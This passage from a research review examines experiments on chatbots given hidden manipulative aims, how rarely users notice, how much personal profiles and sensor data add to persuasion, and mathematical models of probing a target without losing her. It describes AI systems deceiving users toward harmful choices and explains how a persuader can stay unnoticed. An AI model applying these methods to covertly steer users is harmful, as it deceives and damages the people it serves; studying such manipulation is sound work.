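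In the financial decisions, people using either manipulative chatbot switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases. The rate with the helpful chatbot was much lower, though the paper reports it as 28.3 per cent in one place and 35.8 per cent in another. In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42 per cent with the manipulative chatbots and 12.8 per cent with the helpful one.

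Nobody asked these participants whether they had suspected anything. Some mentioned it unprompted in their feedback:

| Chatbot | Suspicion, financial decisions | Suspicion, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

These figures are minimums, because some people may have been suspicious without saying so. In every manipulated group, at least three quarters of people described the chatbot as helpful. Suspicion was less common in the emotional decisions, where the differences between chatbots could be due to chance. A person describing a quarrel with a friend may not expect the adviser to have an interest in the outcome.

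In the financial decisions, adding tactics roughly doubled the share of people who voiced suspicion, but it didn't make people any more likely to switch to a harmful option. The groups were small, at about 39 people each, so the doubling was from roughly 5 people to 11. The tactics may also have had some effect short of a switch, because people's ratings of the harmful option moved further when the chatbot used them. Still, the result shows that a chatbot can be less conspicuous and cause just as many switches. In the bookshop, by contrast, the conspicuous tactics seem to have been responsible for much of the persuasion, and avoiding notice meant doing without them.

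Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested hidden aims on a larger scale. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask a chatbot for everyday advice, such as on money or relationships. Some chatbots had a hidden aim that would harm the user, such as encouraging emotional dependence or unnecessary spending. Others had one that would benefit the user, and a control group talked to neutral chatbots. Half of the chatbots also had a profile of the user's personality, values and circumstances, with instructions to use it.

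People rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Belief moved about 10 points toward the chatbot's aim when that aim was harmful and hardly at all when it was beneficial. Many people already agreed with the beneficial statements and had little room to move, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that bad advice is more persuasive than good advice. Giving the chatbot the profile made no reliable difference. With a harmful aim, belief rose by 10.4 points when the chatbot had the profile and 9.7 when it didn't.

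Shen and colleagues also asked participants afterwards how manipulative the chatbot had been, which they defined as having a hidden incentive. Their main results cover changes in belief but don't include the share of people who noticed the aim. The study therefore confirms that hidden aims can work on people who ask for ordinary advice, but it doesn't provide an estimate of p.

Two trained annotators read a sample of the conversations, which gives some idea of how visible the manipulation was to people looking for it. They agreed on which tactic the chatbot was using in only 55 per cent of 98 replies. They agreed much more closely on how strongly it was pursuing a hidden aim, scoring .80 where 1 is perfect agreement, although this covers only 17 conversations. An attentive reader may therefore be able to see that a chatbot is steering someone even when the exact technique is unclear. The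 person in the conversation has less attention to spare and no instructions to look for a hidden aim. How crude the chatbot is also matters, since several people in the DISARM pilot recognised the manipulation by themselves when the chatbot was overt.

### Attempts that nobody notices

Suppose a researcher asks people to recall a time when someone tried to manipulate them and to describe what they did about it. Most will probably describe how they resisted. Their answers could make manipulation seem to fail more often than it does, because they include only the attempts that people noticed. A customer who was persuaded by a salesman's technique without recognising it remembers making a sensible purchase, so she has nothing to report.

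This selection can make noticing persuasion seem to protect people even when it has no effect. Suppose salesmen make 80 subtle attempts and 20 clumsy ones. Each subtle attempt moves the customer 4 points and each clumsy one moves her 1 point, whether or not she notices. Customers notice 5 per cent of the subtle attempts and 75 per cent of the clumsy ones, or 4 subtle and 15 clumsy attempts. The 19 noticed attempts then have an average effect of 1.6 points, and the 81 unnoticed ones an average of 3.8. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that noticing more than halves the effect, because the clumsy attempts were both weaker and easier to notice.

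Comparing people in the same group who did and didn't notice the persuasion can also produce the opposite error, making noticing look less protective than it is. In the bookshop, the vigorous pitch was both more persuasive and more noticeable than the concealed one. If some conversations within a group were more vigorous than others, the people who noticed would tend to be those who had faced the strongest persuasion.

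Experiments avoid part of the problem because researchers make the persuasion attempts themselves and can count those that nobody noticed. That is how we know that more than three quarters of the people who talked to the openly persuading chatbot reported nothing. But researchers still decide which attempts to study. *Priming Skepticism*, an article on research methods, points out that studies have often used material focused on scepticism to make people think about persuasion, because scholars assumed that persuasion knowledge always goes with distrust. Such material arouses distrust, so people will naturally seem to resist once they notice an attempt. Isaac and Grayson found a different reaction only because they also studied tactics that people consider credible.

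Ethics also limits what researchers can try. Shen and colleagues left out extreme and illegal harms, and Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions and excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable. These precautions are right, but they mean we know least about how people under strain notice persuasion. By Campbell and Kirmani's account, these people have the least mental capacity to spare for noticing it.

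## Experiments on how much a persuader gains by learning about the individual

The protective argument assumes that a manipulator has to probe the target for information. Whether he has to depends on how much better a pitch tailored to the target works than a good standard one, and on how much of the necessary information he can gather without the target noticing.

### What a profile adds to an argument

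The largest test of this gain is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Chatbots argued for one of 707 political positions, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

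Some chatbots, chosen at random, received information about the person they were talking to. The simplest method gave the chatbot the person's first rating and a few sentences she had written to explain it. More elaborate methods added nine facts, such as age, party and how much the issue mattered to her, and used them to train the chatbot or select its replies. On average, personal information increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method increased it by more than 1 point. Chatbots without this information moved people 8.5 points, according to a later version of the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, so the gain was about 5 per cent.

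Other changes to the chatbots gained much more:

| Change | Points gained | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the target | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (AI companies' own models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 |

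The reward model was a second AI model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

Facts seem to have produced most of the persuasion. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, although the versions that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. Two strategies that depend on the individual did worse than telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which fits the argument to the target's moral values, and deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning in which the persuader draws out the person's views before arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues don't establish why deep canvassing did badly, but in a seven-turn conversation,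 asking questions leaves fewer turns for presenting evidence.

The 5 per cent covers only what a chatbot gained from having information about a person in advance. Every chatbot, with or without a profile, could read and respond to what people wrote. If a woman said in her first message that she opposed a policy because of its cost, both kinds of chatbot could address that objection. The advantage of conversation over a written message comes partly from adapting to such replies, but also from longer exposure and more facts. Researchers could separate these effects by showing people a transcript of the chatbot's conversation with somebody else.

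### A smaller experiment that seemed to show more

Two of the researchers behind the bookshop experiment had earlier reported an apparently large gain from very little information. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

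With those facts, GPT-4 raised by 81 per cent the odds that people would agree more with the opposing side, compared with a human opponent who knew nothing about them. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 per cent, which could be due to chance. Human opponents who had the facts did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because they had so little time to use them.

The 81 per cent combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it personal facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without those facts isolates the second effect, a 49 per cent gain in the odds. The original paper reported this gain as statistically significant (p = .04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that a calculation error had produced that p-value. The correct value is .07, and the plausible range for the effect runs from a loss of 3 per cent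 to a gain of 128 per cent. They now say that this comparison alone can't conclusively establish that personalisation helped.

There was little evidence even before the correction, since each type of opponent appeared in only 150 debates. The range includes no gain, a tiny gain like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, and a very large gain, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. The one with the far larger sample gives the better estimate, at least for political conversations with a chatbot.

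The gain may also really have been larger in the debates. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so its choice of argument mattered a great deal. By contrast, one of Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive chatbots made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and that many claims probably include some that appeal to any given person. The debate researchers suspect that the six facts about the opponent changed which issues GPT-4 raised, because its writing style hardly changed. Along with the facts, GPT-4 was given an instruction to use them "astutely" to convince the opponent, and this instruction may itself have made its arguments more persuasive.

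In the debates without a personalised GPT-4, people tended to become more attached to the side they were arguing. They may have persuaded themselves, since they had just spent several minutes arguing for it. Resentment of manipulation probably had little to do with this movement away from the persuader.

Other experiments also have conflicting results. In four studies with 1,788 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile had more influence than unmatched ones. A profile may help more with a single message than in a conversation, because the writer of a single message has to guess what suits the reader. In Shen and colleagues' experiment on everyday advice, by contrast, giving the chatbot a detailed profile made no reliable difference.

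GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newest models Hackenburg and colleagues tested date from the spring of 2025. Later models may make better use of the same information.

### How much noticing a small gain can pay for

Learning about a person helps a persuader only if people differ in what persuades them. Suppose 70 customers in 100 respond best to talk of safety and the other 30 to talk of resale value. The right topic moves a customer 10 points and the wrong one 6. A salesman who talks to everyone about safety averages 8.8 points. If he always knew which topic suited each customer, he would average 10, or 14 per cent more. If he guessed from age and family and was right 80 per cent of the time, he would average 9.2, which is less than 5 per cent above 8.8. A small gain from personal information can therefore mean that people are much alike, or that the information is a poor guide to how they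 differ.

If noticing a pitch halves its effect, as disclosure of a chatbot's instructions roughly did, then a pitch that is 5 per cent stronger beats the standard one only while fewer than about 10 per cent of people notice it. The two ends of Hackenburg and colleagues' confidence interval give limits of 5 and 14 per cent. This assumes that nobody notices the standard pitch. If 22 per cent of people would notice that one too, as they did with the openly persuading chatbot in the bookshop, probing could alert about 9 more people in every 100 before its advantage disappeared.

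The limit is much higher when the wrong pitch backfires. In the earlier reverse psychology example, where one customer in ten was a contrarian, the ordinary pitch gained an average of 1.5 points. A salesman who could spot the contrarians and reverse his pitch for them would average 2.1 points, 40 per cent more, and probing would still beat the ordinary pitch until about 57 per cent of customers noticed the probing. If the political experiments included many contrarians, the profiles didn't help the chatbots exploit them.

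So a persuader with a strong standard argument has little reason to take risks to profile a target. But he may not have to take any, because much of what he could learn about her is available without talking to her.

### Sources of information, from hidden to obvious

The table below orders the ways of learning what works on someone by how much she can see of them.

| Source | What the salesman does | What the customer could notice |
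|---|---|---|
| Data on other people | Studies which pitch sold cars to earlier customers like her | Nothing, since he collected none of it from her |
| Existing records | Looks up her service history or buys data on her household | Only a slip, such as a remark about something she never told him |
| What she volunteers | Remembers that she mentioned a long commute | That he listens |
| Ordinary questions | Asks what she drives now | The questions, though an honest salesman would ask them too |
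| Test messages | Brings up safety, watches her face, then tries resale value | Changes of subject and, after enough of them, a pattern |
| Open pressure | Asks her to sign today to find out what is holding her back | The pressure itself |

This order is based on what people can openly see. How often they actually notice could follow a different order, since a clumsy use of records may be more obvious than a well-placed question.

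Data on other people can be surprisingly useful for steering an individual's choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built computer programs, called adversaries, to steer people's choices in simple games. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay, with the goal of making players prefer one particular square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just make that square pay every time.

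Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game, then trained the adversary against this imitation. When the adversary played against 157 new people, they chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. It did this mainly by placing the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so players seldom saw them. Its strategy was specific to human players, since an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the imitation humans to choose the target only 58 per cent of the time.

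The adversary in this game also tracked each player's choices as the game went on, so it used some information about the individual. In a second game, the adversary used no such information. Players had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw a rarer one, and the adversary could change only when the rare shapes appeared. It had learned from 770 other people and received none of the new players' responses, so there was no probing for them to detect. They still made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

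These were games played for pennies, without any arguments, and the paper doesn't report whether players suspected anything. Pressing a key at the wrong moment is also very different from buying the wrong car. But Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model applied the same idea to political persuasion by learning from earlier conversations with other people what was likely to persuade the next person.

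People tend to recognise a persuasion attempt when the persuader displays personal information taken from existing records or volunteered by them. In a 2008 study, the marketing professor Tiffany White and three colleagues asked undergraduates about marketing emails that displayed varying amounts of personal data, from a name and home town to tastes in reading or cooking. According to the University of Illinois' *Personal information in e-mail marketing can backfire, study indicates*, the amount made no difference if the offer was valuable and the email explained how the data related to it. When the offer seemed of little use and the email did not explain this, highly personalised emails provoked reactance and made students less willing to click.

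White described this as a boomerang effect. But the study compared more personalised emails with less personalised ones, so it shows resistance without showing whether any email was worse than none. It also measured what students said they would do rather than what they did. The most useful detail for a manipulator is that the data were of a kind people had provided voluntarily, so students could object to the display of information even when they did not object to its collection.

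A salesman can easily avoid that objection. If he knows from the service records that the customer has twins, he can start with the car that has the widest back seat without mentioning the twins, and she will see only a sensible suggestion. If she told him about the twins herself, he can say so and give the reason that the emails lacked. A persuader can therefore still use nearly all he knows despite reactance of the kind White and colleagues found, as long as he is careful about how openly he shows it.

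### Reading the body instead of asking

With sensors, a persuader can learn about a person during a conversation without asking questions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets and argue with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that opposed opinions they held. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes. In two of them, the chatbot received headset data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. The headset looked and felt the same throughout, and people learned about the sensing only after their second conversation.

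Opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53 per cent) and 12 of 46 without it (26 per cent), and away from it in six conversations of each kind. These figures combine the conversations before and after people learned about the sensing. On average, opinions shifted 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position with sensing, on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 1.07. Before the disclosure, people also rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it had the sensing data, by 1.42 points out of 7.

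This gain is much larger than the 5 per cent from a political profile, but there are good reasons to doubt that it came from knowing the person's state. The study had only 24 people, and each conversation was on a different topic that the person had picked. More importantly, the chatbot's instructions changed along with the data. A chatbot that has to choose a tone for every reply may argue better even if its guess about the person is wrong.

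In a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues, four researchers judged whether the chatbot had adapted its replies to an emotion, without knowing how it had produced each one. They saw adaptation in 99.6 per cent of judgements when the chatbot had both the heart-rate and pupil-size data and the instruction to use them, in 15.1 per cent with the instruction alone and in 2.8 per cent with the data alone. Adding the data to the instruction therefore changed the replies visibly, but that doesn't show that the chatbot interpreted the data correctly. Wei and colleagues themselves treat heart rate and pupil size as ambiguous clues to emotion, not as measures of it. A better control would have given the chatbot the same instruction with another person's data.

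The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had the sensor data. Question marks appeared in 68 per cent of its replies with sensing and 92 per cent without, and the conversations were slightly shorter with sensing. This shows that sensing changed the chatbot's style, but it doesn't establish that sensing replaced questions meant to collect information, because some of the questions were rhetorical, such as whether the value of art is limited to human creation.

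Even people who knew about the sensing found it hard to detect. One said that during the chat "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". After the disclosure, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as much as before. The disclosure always came halfway through, so its effect can't be separated from those of tiredness and practice. If the pattern is real, knowing that a persuader has a source of information doesn't help people much when they can't see how the persuader uses it.

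### How long it takes to learn by trial and error

A persuader with no records or sensor data about a person can still probe by trying one tactic after another and keeping whatever works, but this takes surprisingly many attempts.

Suppose the salesman wants to know whether safety or resale value works better on one customer. Each time he tries a topic, her willingness to buy changes by an amount that also depends on her mood and other things. Let d be the true difference between the two topics' average effects, divided by the standard deviation of this ordinary variation. If he tries each topic n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), in the same units as d.

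Scientists usually accept a difference as real if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want an 80 per cent chance of getting such a result when the difference exists, which they call 80 per cent power. For that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), and therefore n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d², or about 16/d²

If d is 0.5, which psychologists consider a medium-sized effect, the salesman needs about 63 attempts with each topic, or 126 altogether. If d is 0.25, he needs about 250 with each, because halving the difference quadruples the number. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, the typical choice between two forms of message made a difference of r = .10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2 and requires about 390 attempts with each. However, that effect size comes from comparing different people. One person's reactions may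 vary less than reactions across many people, in which case the salesman would need fewer attempts to identify the better tactic.

Learning which tactic works better on someone is no easier if the persuader sees only whether she says yes or no. He would need about 385 attempts with each tactic to tell one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 50 per cent.

Nobody can pitch a car to the same customer 126 times, but a chatbot that someone uses every day could make one attempt a day and finish in about four months, or in 16 months if d is 0.25. Each attempt also gives the user a chance to notice it. If she has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, and the chances are independent, the probability that she notices at least one of the 126 is 72 per cent. The attempts would also interfere with each other. Once a customer has accepted that the car is safe, the salesman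 can't measure how well that point works by making it to her again.

Dezfouli and colleagues write that training an adversary directly on people would be unfeasible, because people respond slowly and the program needs many examples. They trained the adversary for the game with the squares only against the imitation, and tested versions of it after as many as 900,000 rounds.

### Why a manipulator can settle for less

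The formula gives the number of attempts needed to satisfy a scientist, and a manipulator has lower standards. He only has to choose well more often than he would by guessing. If he tries both tactics equally often and then picks the one that did better, his chance of picking the right one is as follows, assuming that the variation follows a bell curve:

| Attempts with each tactic | Right choice if d = 0.5 | Right choice if d = 0.25 |
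|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 57% |
| 10 | 87% | 71% |
| 63 | 99.7% | 92% |

He can therefore learn quite a lot from ten attempts with each tactic, and when the tactics hardly differ, he loses little by picking the wrong one. But he has only two tactics to choose between. The chatbot in the DISARM experiment could choose among 17, and trying each of them ten times would take 170 attempts.

He can also start with a better guess. If data on other customers suggest that someone like her probably cares about safety, he begins there and uses her reactions only to correct the guess. The adversary in the game with the squares similarly combined a general model of human players with each player's latest choices. Some manipulators may not need to learn about the individual at all. Sabour and colleagues' chatbots with a hidden aim got people to switch to harmful options about as often whether or not they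 had a set of psychological tactics, so learning which tactic suited each person may not have helped them much.

### When an answer replaces many attempts

The calculation assumes that each attempt yields a single noisy number, but in a conversation the customer also talks. If the salesman mentions resale value and she says "I keep my cars until they fall apart", he learns that resale value won't persuade her and that reliability, which he hadn't thought of trying, might. One answer can rule out several tactics and explain why, which a yes or no can't do.

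Less dramatic replies also help if they show her reaction more precisely. Suppose the salesman can judge from her tone and choice of words how she took a point, and this halves the noise in each observation. Then d doubles, and the number of attempts he needs with each tactic falls to a quarter, from 63 to 16.

Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model partly tests how much a persuader gains from reading a person's replies, because it used the conversation so far to predict the effect of the next message. It increased the persuasive effect of the open-source chatbots by 2.32 points. The messages it selected also contained more facts, with about 1.15 additional claims per conversation, but at 0.30 points per claim these would explain only about a third of a point. The rest could come from a better fit between the message and the person, or equally from choosing messages that would have worked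 better on anyone. The gain was much smaller for the companies' own models, perhaps because their drafts resembled each other and left less to choose from.

A person's replies reduce the number of attempts a persuader needs only if they reliably show what influences that person. Often they don't, because people can't report an influence they haven't recognised. The students whom Williams and colleagues asked about flossing could hardly have explained that the question itself would change how often they flossed. People also hide many of their reactions out of politeness, and in the DISARM experiment much of the resistance never showed in what participants wrote.

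A customer who notices a salesman probing for information can mislead him as well as hide her reaction. She can name a budget $3,000 below her real one, or pretend to like a rival model, and he will adapt his pitch to the false information. He then loses accurate information about her as well as influence over her, and he may not realize he has lost either.

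## Mathematical models of learning about a target who may withdraw

A persuader who tries out tactics on one person can lose that person's attention, patience or honest answers. Computer scientists and economists have calculated how such losses affect a learner, mostly with websites and online sellers in mind. Their results follow from assumptions about the target, so they can't show how people behave, but they do show which assumptions make testing tactics useless and which let the learner test them with almost no loss.

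Most of these models concern a choice between exploring and exploiting. A salesman who knows that talking about safety works fairly well on a customer exploits that knowledge by talking about safety again. He explores by trying resale value instead, which may work better or may waste his turn. His regret is how much worse he does than someone who already knew which arguments work best on her.

Researchers usually ask how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner never improves. If it grows more slowly, his average loss per round shrinks toward zero. These are the growth rates that occur in the models below, with logarithms to base 2:

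| Growth of regret | After 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| log log T | 3 | 4 |
| log T | 10 | 20 |
| √T | 32 | 1,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 100 | 10,000 |
| T^(3/4) | 178 | 31,623 |
| T | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The actual regret is some multiple of these numbers, and the multiple differs from model to model.

### A user who leaves for good

Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, studied a platform that earns more the harder it pushes a user, until the user leaves. For example, a news site gains from sending more emails until the reader unsubscribes. Each user has a threshold that the platform doesn't know, though it knows how thresholds vary across users. In every round, the platform chooses an action x, such as a number of emails, and earns a reward r(x) if x is within the threshold. If x exceeds the threshold, the platform earns nothing and the user leaves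 forever.

Johari and Schmit proved that the platform's best plan is to choose one action and never change it. They had expected something like starting gently and pushing a little harder each time the user stays.

While the user stays, the platform learns only that she is still there, so any plan amounts to a list of actions fixed in advance. The platform earns the reward r(x) for an action x only if the user's threshold is at least x, so its expected reward in that round is at most r(x) times the share of users who tolerate x. Some action x* maximizes this product, and no round of any plan can earn more on average than the product at x*. A platform that plays x* every time earns this maximum in every round, because a user who tolerates x* once will always tolerate it, which proves that no other plan can do better.

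Johari and Schmit also explain why the information has no value. Suppose the platform plans to take a mild action first and a stronger one second. If the user stays after the mild action, the platform learns that her threshold is at least as high as that action's level. But it could have assumed this from the start, because a user with a lower threshold would leave whichever action came first. The platform learns something it could not have assumed only when the user leaves, and by then it can't use the information.

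Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reward equals the action. An action x then earns x(1 − x) per round on average, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/2. At that action, half the users leave immediately and the other half stay forever. A platform that knew each user's threshold would play that threshold and earn 1/2 per round on average. Without this knowledge, the platform earns only half as much, and it can't recover any of the difference by probing. A platform that raises its action from 0.1 to 0.5 in equal steps over five rounds earns 0.95 in total, compared with 1.25 for one that plays 0.5 throughout.

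The protective argument is as strong as it can be in this model, since the threat of leaving makes it pointless to probe an individual. But the target still gets limited protection. A salesman who followed the result would put every customer under the same fairly heavy pressure, drive away half of them and profit from the rest. Very tolerant customers gain the most, because he could have pushed them much harder if he had known how tolerant they were.

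The result partly depends on the threshold being fixed. If a user's tolerance changes at random from round to round, repeating one action is still best, but the action should be milder, because a user who tolerates it in one round may not tolerate it in the next. With evenly spread thresholds and a reward that loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay, the best action falls from 0.5 to about 0.24. If tolerance is partly stable and partly random, the best action generally increases over time. Johari and Schmit could not calculate this best plan, but they showed that a constant action does nearly as well when the random part is either small or very large.

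### Learning from other users

So far, the platform is assumed to know how thresholds vary in the population. A new platform would have to learn this, which it can do by interacting with many users in turn. Johari and Schmit analysed a method that uses one constant action with each user and gradually favours the actions that have earned most, while still trying those it has seldom used. Its regret over n users grows no faster than √(n log n). In some populations, any method that keeps to a constant action for each user has regret of at least order √n, so their method is close to the best of this kind. Nobody knew whether a method that varies its actions within one user's visit could do better.

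In a simulation with 2,000 users, a simpler method did best. It first learned the thresholds of 110 users, which a real platform could do by gradually pushing each user harder until they left. It then calculated the best constant action and used it on everyone else. This method had an advantage because it was given the reward for each action, which the other methods had to estimate.

A manipulator can therefore find probing worthwhile even when no individual will tolerate it, as long as he can accept losing some people. The platform probes only the first 110 users. It uses their departures to choose an action for the other 1,890, who have no probing to notice.

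### A target who gives second chances

Few customers leave at the first pushy remark, so Johari and Schmit also considered "soft" abandonment, in which a user stays with probability p after the platform crosses her threshold. The platform earns nothing in that round, but if she stays, it gains the useful information that it went too far.

A two-round version shows why. Thresholds are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward equals the action, and the user always stays for the second round. A constant action of 0.5 earns an average total of 0.50. The platform earns 0.57, or 14 per cent more, if it opens with 0.57, repeats this if the user accepts it, and drops to 0.29 if she doesn't. If users stay only half the time after a refusal, the best opening is 0.53 and the gain falls to 7 per cent.

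Over many rounds, the best plan resembles a guessing game in which each answer narrows the range, but the platform stops testing before it finds the user's exact threshold. Johari and Schmit call this partial learning. In their example with p = 0.5, the platform never pushes a user with a threshold of 0.9 close to that level. Once it has a fairly good idea of what she tolerates, it risks more from another test than it could gain. This holds even when users never leave, because the platform still loses one round's reward when a test fails.

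The risk of losing the user also affects how boldly the platform starts. When users nearly always forgive, it starts above 0.5 to find the tolerant ones. When they rarely forgive and the platform values the future highly, it starts below 0.5, because even a user with a low threshold is worth keeping for a long time.

Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh (2021), in *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience*, instead gave each user a level of patience, which is the number of actions above her threshold that she tolerates before leaving. In one of their examples, a buyer stops negotiating after too many offers above the most he would pay. The platform narrows its estimate of a user's threshold with each reaction. If she accepts 0.3 and objects to 0.6, her threshold lies between them. The best plan differs from person to person in this model, so adapting to the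 individual is useful again. How long the platform takes to adapt to a user depends on her patience, not on how many users came before her.

The regret in this model grows with the number of users to the power of 2/3, faster than in Johari and Schmit's. But Rangi and colleagues compare the learner with an ideal platform that adapts to each person and knows how much patience she has left, a much more demanding standard than the best constant action. The faster growth therefore doesn't mean that patient users are harder to exploit.

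*Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) models a video app whose user is more likely to leave when both the current video and the previous one disappoint her. The proposed algorithm experiments after a video she liked and avoids risk after one she didn't. Suppose she leaves only after two disappointments in a row, and the best kind of video pleases her 90 per cent of the time. The app then loses ten times as much by showing her an inferior kind right after a disappointment as by showing it after a success. A salesman would likewise do better to try a new approach when the customer has just responded well than when she has just responded badly.

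Platforms also have reason to stop experimenting when they are trying to identify which known type a user is. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such problems, a platform following the best plan settles on a final choice after a finite number of recommendations. In all of these models, the risk that a target will leave limits how much a persuader probes, but probing is useless only when the target leaves at the first offence.

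### Probing from the safe side

The platforms above vary how hard they push but don't make an argument. Economists model argument as Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender who knows the facts of each case publicly commits to a rule for which messages to send. The receiver draws her conclusions from the message and the rule, then acts. The sender can't lie about the rule, but can influence the receiver by choosing how much to reveal.

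*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) added a receiver who gives messages too little weight. Its running example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. Suppose the marketplace wants a merchant to check as many orders as possible, but she checks an order only if she believes the risk of fraud is at least 60 per cent. One order in four is fraudulent, so without a warning she checks nothing. The marketplace can warn her about every fraudulent order and add false alarms. The more false alarms it adds, the more orders she checks, until the warnings become so unreliable that she ignores them all.

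How many false alarms she accepts depends on how strongly she reacts to evidence. If a warning should raise her estimate from 25 per cent to some higher figure, she moves only a fixed fraction of the way. Pan and colleagues call this fraction her bias level, although a higher level means less bias, and in their numerical illustration it is 0.70. The marketplace doesn't know it and has to guess. This is what happens over 1,200 orders, of which 300 are fraudulent:

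| Marketplace's guess | Warnings sent | Share of warnings that are correct | Merchant's estimate after a warning | Checks per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 300 | 100% | 77.5% | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | 360 | 83.3% | 65.8% | 0.300 |
| 0.70 (the truth) | 400 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 0.333 |
| 0.80 | 436 | 68.8% | 55.6% | 0 |

The first guess is the lowest value at which she can be persuaded, so it is safe with anyone who can be persuaded. With a cautious guess of 0.60, the marketplace gets only 0.033 fewer checks per order than with the best possible rule. With an aggressive guess of 0.80, it loses all 0.333 checks per order because she no longer acts on any warning.

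A learner that ignores this asymmetry would use binary search, testing the middle of the remaining range and discarding half of it. Many of its tests overshoot, and each overshoot loses a full round. The learner needs about log T tests to become accurate enough for T rounds, so its regret grows like log T.

Pan and colleagues' safe exploration instead starts at the cautious end and moves up in equal steps until a warning fails. The bias level must lie between the last two steps, so the algorithm returns to the lower one and begins a new phase with the step size squared. The step size goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. These five phases reach the precision that binary search reaches after 16 halvings, with at most one overshoot per phase.

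The many small steps add little regret. If the remaining range is 1/16 wide, the next step size is 1/256, so crossing the range takes at most 16 steps. Each step loses at most an amount proportional to 1/16, so the total loss from these steps is about that of a single round, whatever the width of the range. Total regret is therefore proportional to the number of phases, which grows like log log T. Going from about 65,000 rounds to over four billion adds just one phase. Pan and colleagues prove that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly, and extend the method to problems with more than two facts and two actions.

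The marketplace thus loses almost nothing by learning, whereas Johari and Schmit's platform can't gain by learning about a single user. In both models, a learner loses a little by being too cautious and much more by going too far. But a merchant who ignores one warning reads the next as if nothing had happened, while the platform loses all future rewards from a user who leaves. When the marketplace knows the merchant's bias level exactly, it gets 0.083 more checks per order than with the safest rule, so it makes up for one overshoot in four orders.

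Other versions of the model show what makes a receiver hard to learn about. *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) studies a sender who doesn't know how common each state of the world is, such as how often a new channel on a video site produces good content. Its algorithm makes only recommendations that would be worth following under every estimate that remains plausible. Over T rounds, its regret grows like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can do substantially better. The algorithm learns from the channel's content rather than the viewer's behavior, so the viewer has no probing to notice.

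In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026), the receiver also consults a source that the sender can't see, such as a review site. The sender sees only the receiver's final action and must infer the information that source tends to give. The paper's algorithm has regret of roughly T^(3/4), which is tens of thousands after a million rounds, whereas log log T would be about four. The paper doesn't prove that this much regret is unavoidable, so a better algorithm may exist. Still, the comparison suggests that a customer who reads independent reviews is harder to learn about as well as harder to mislead, even if she never suspects the salesman.

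### A target who grows suspicious

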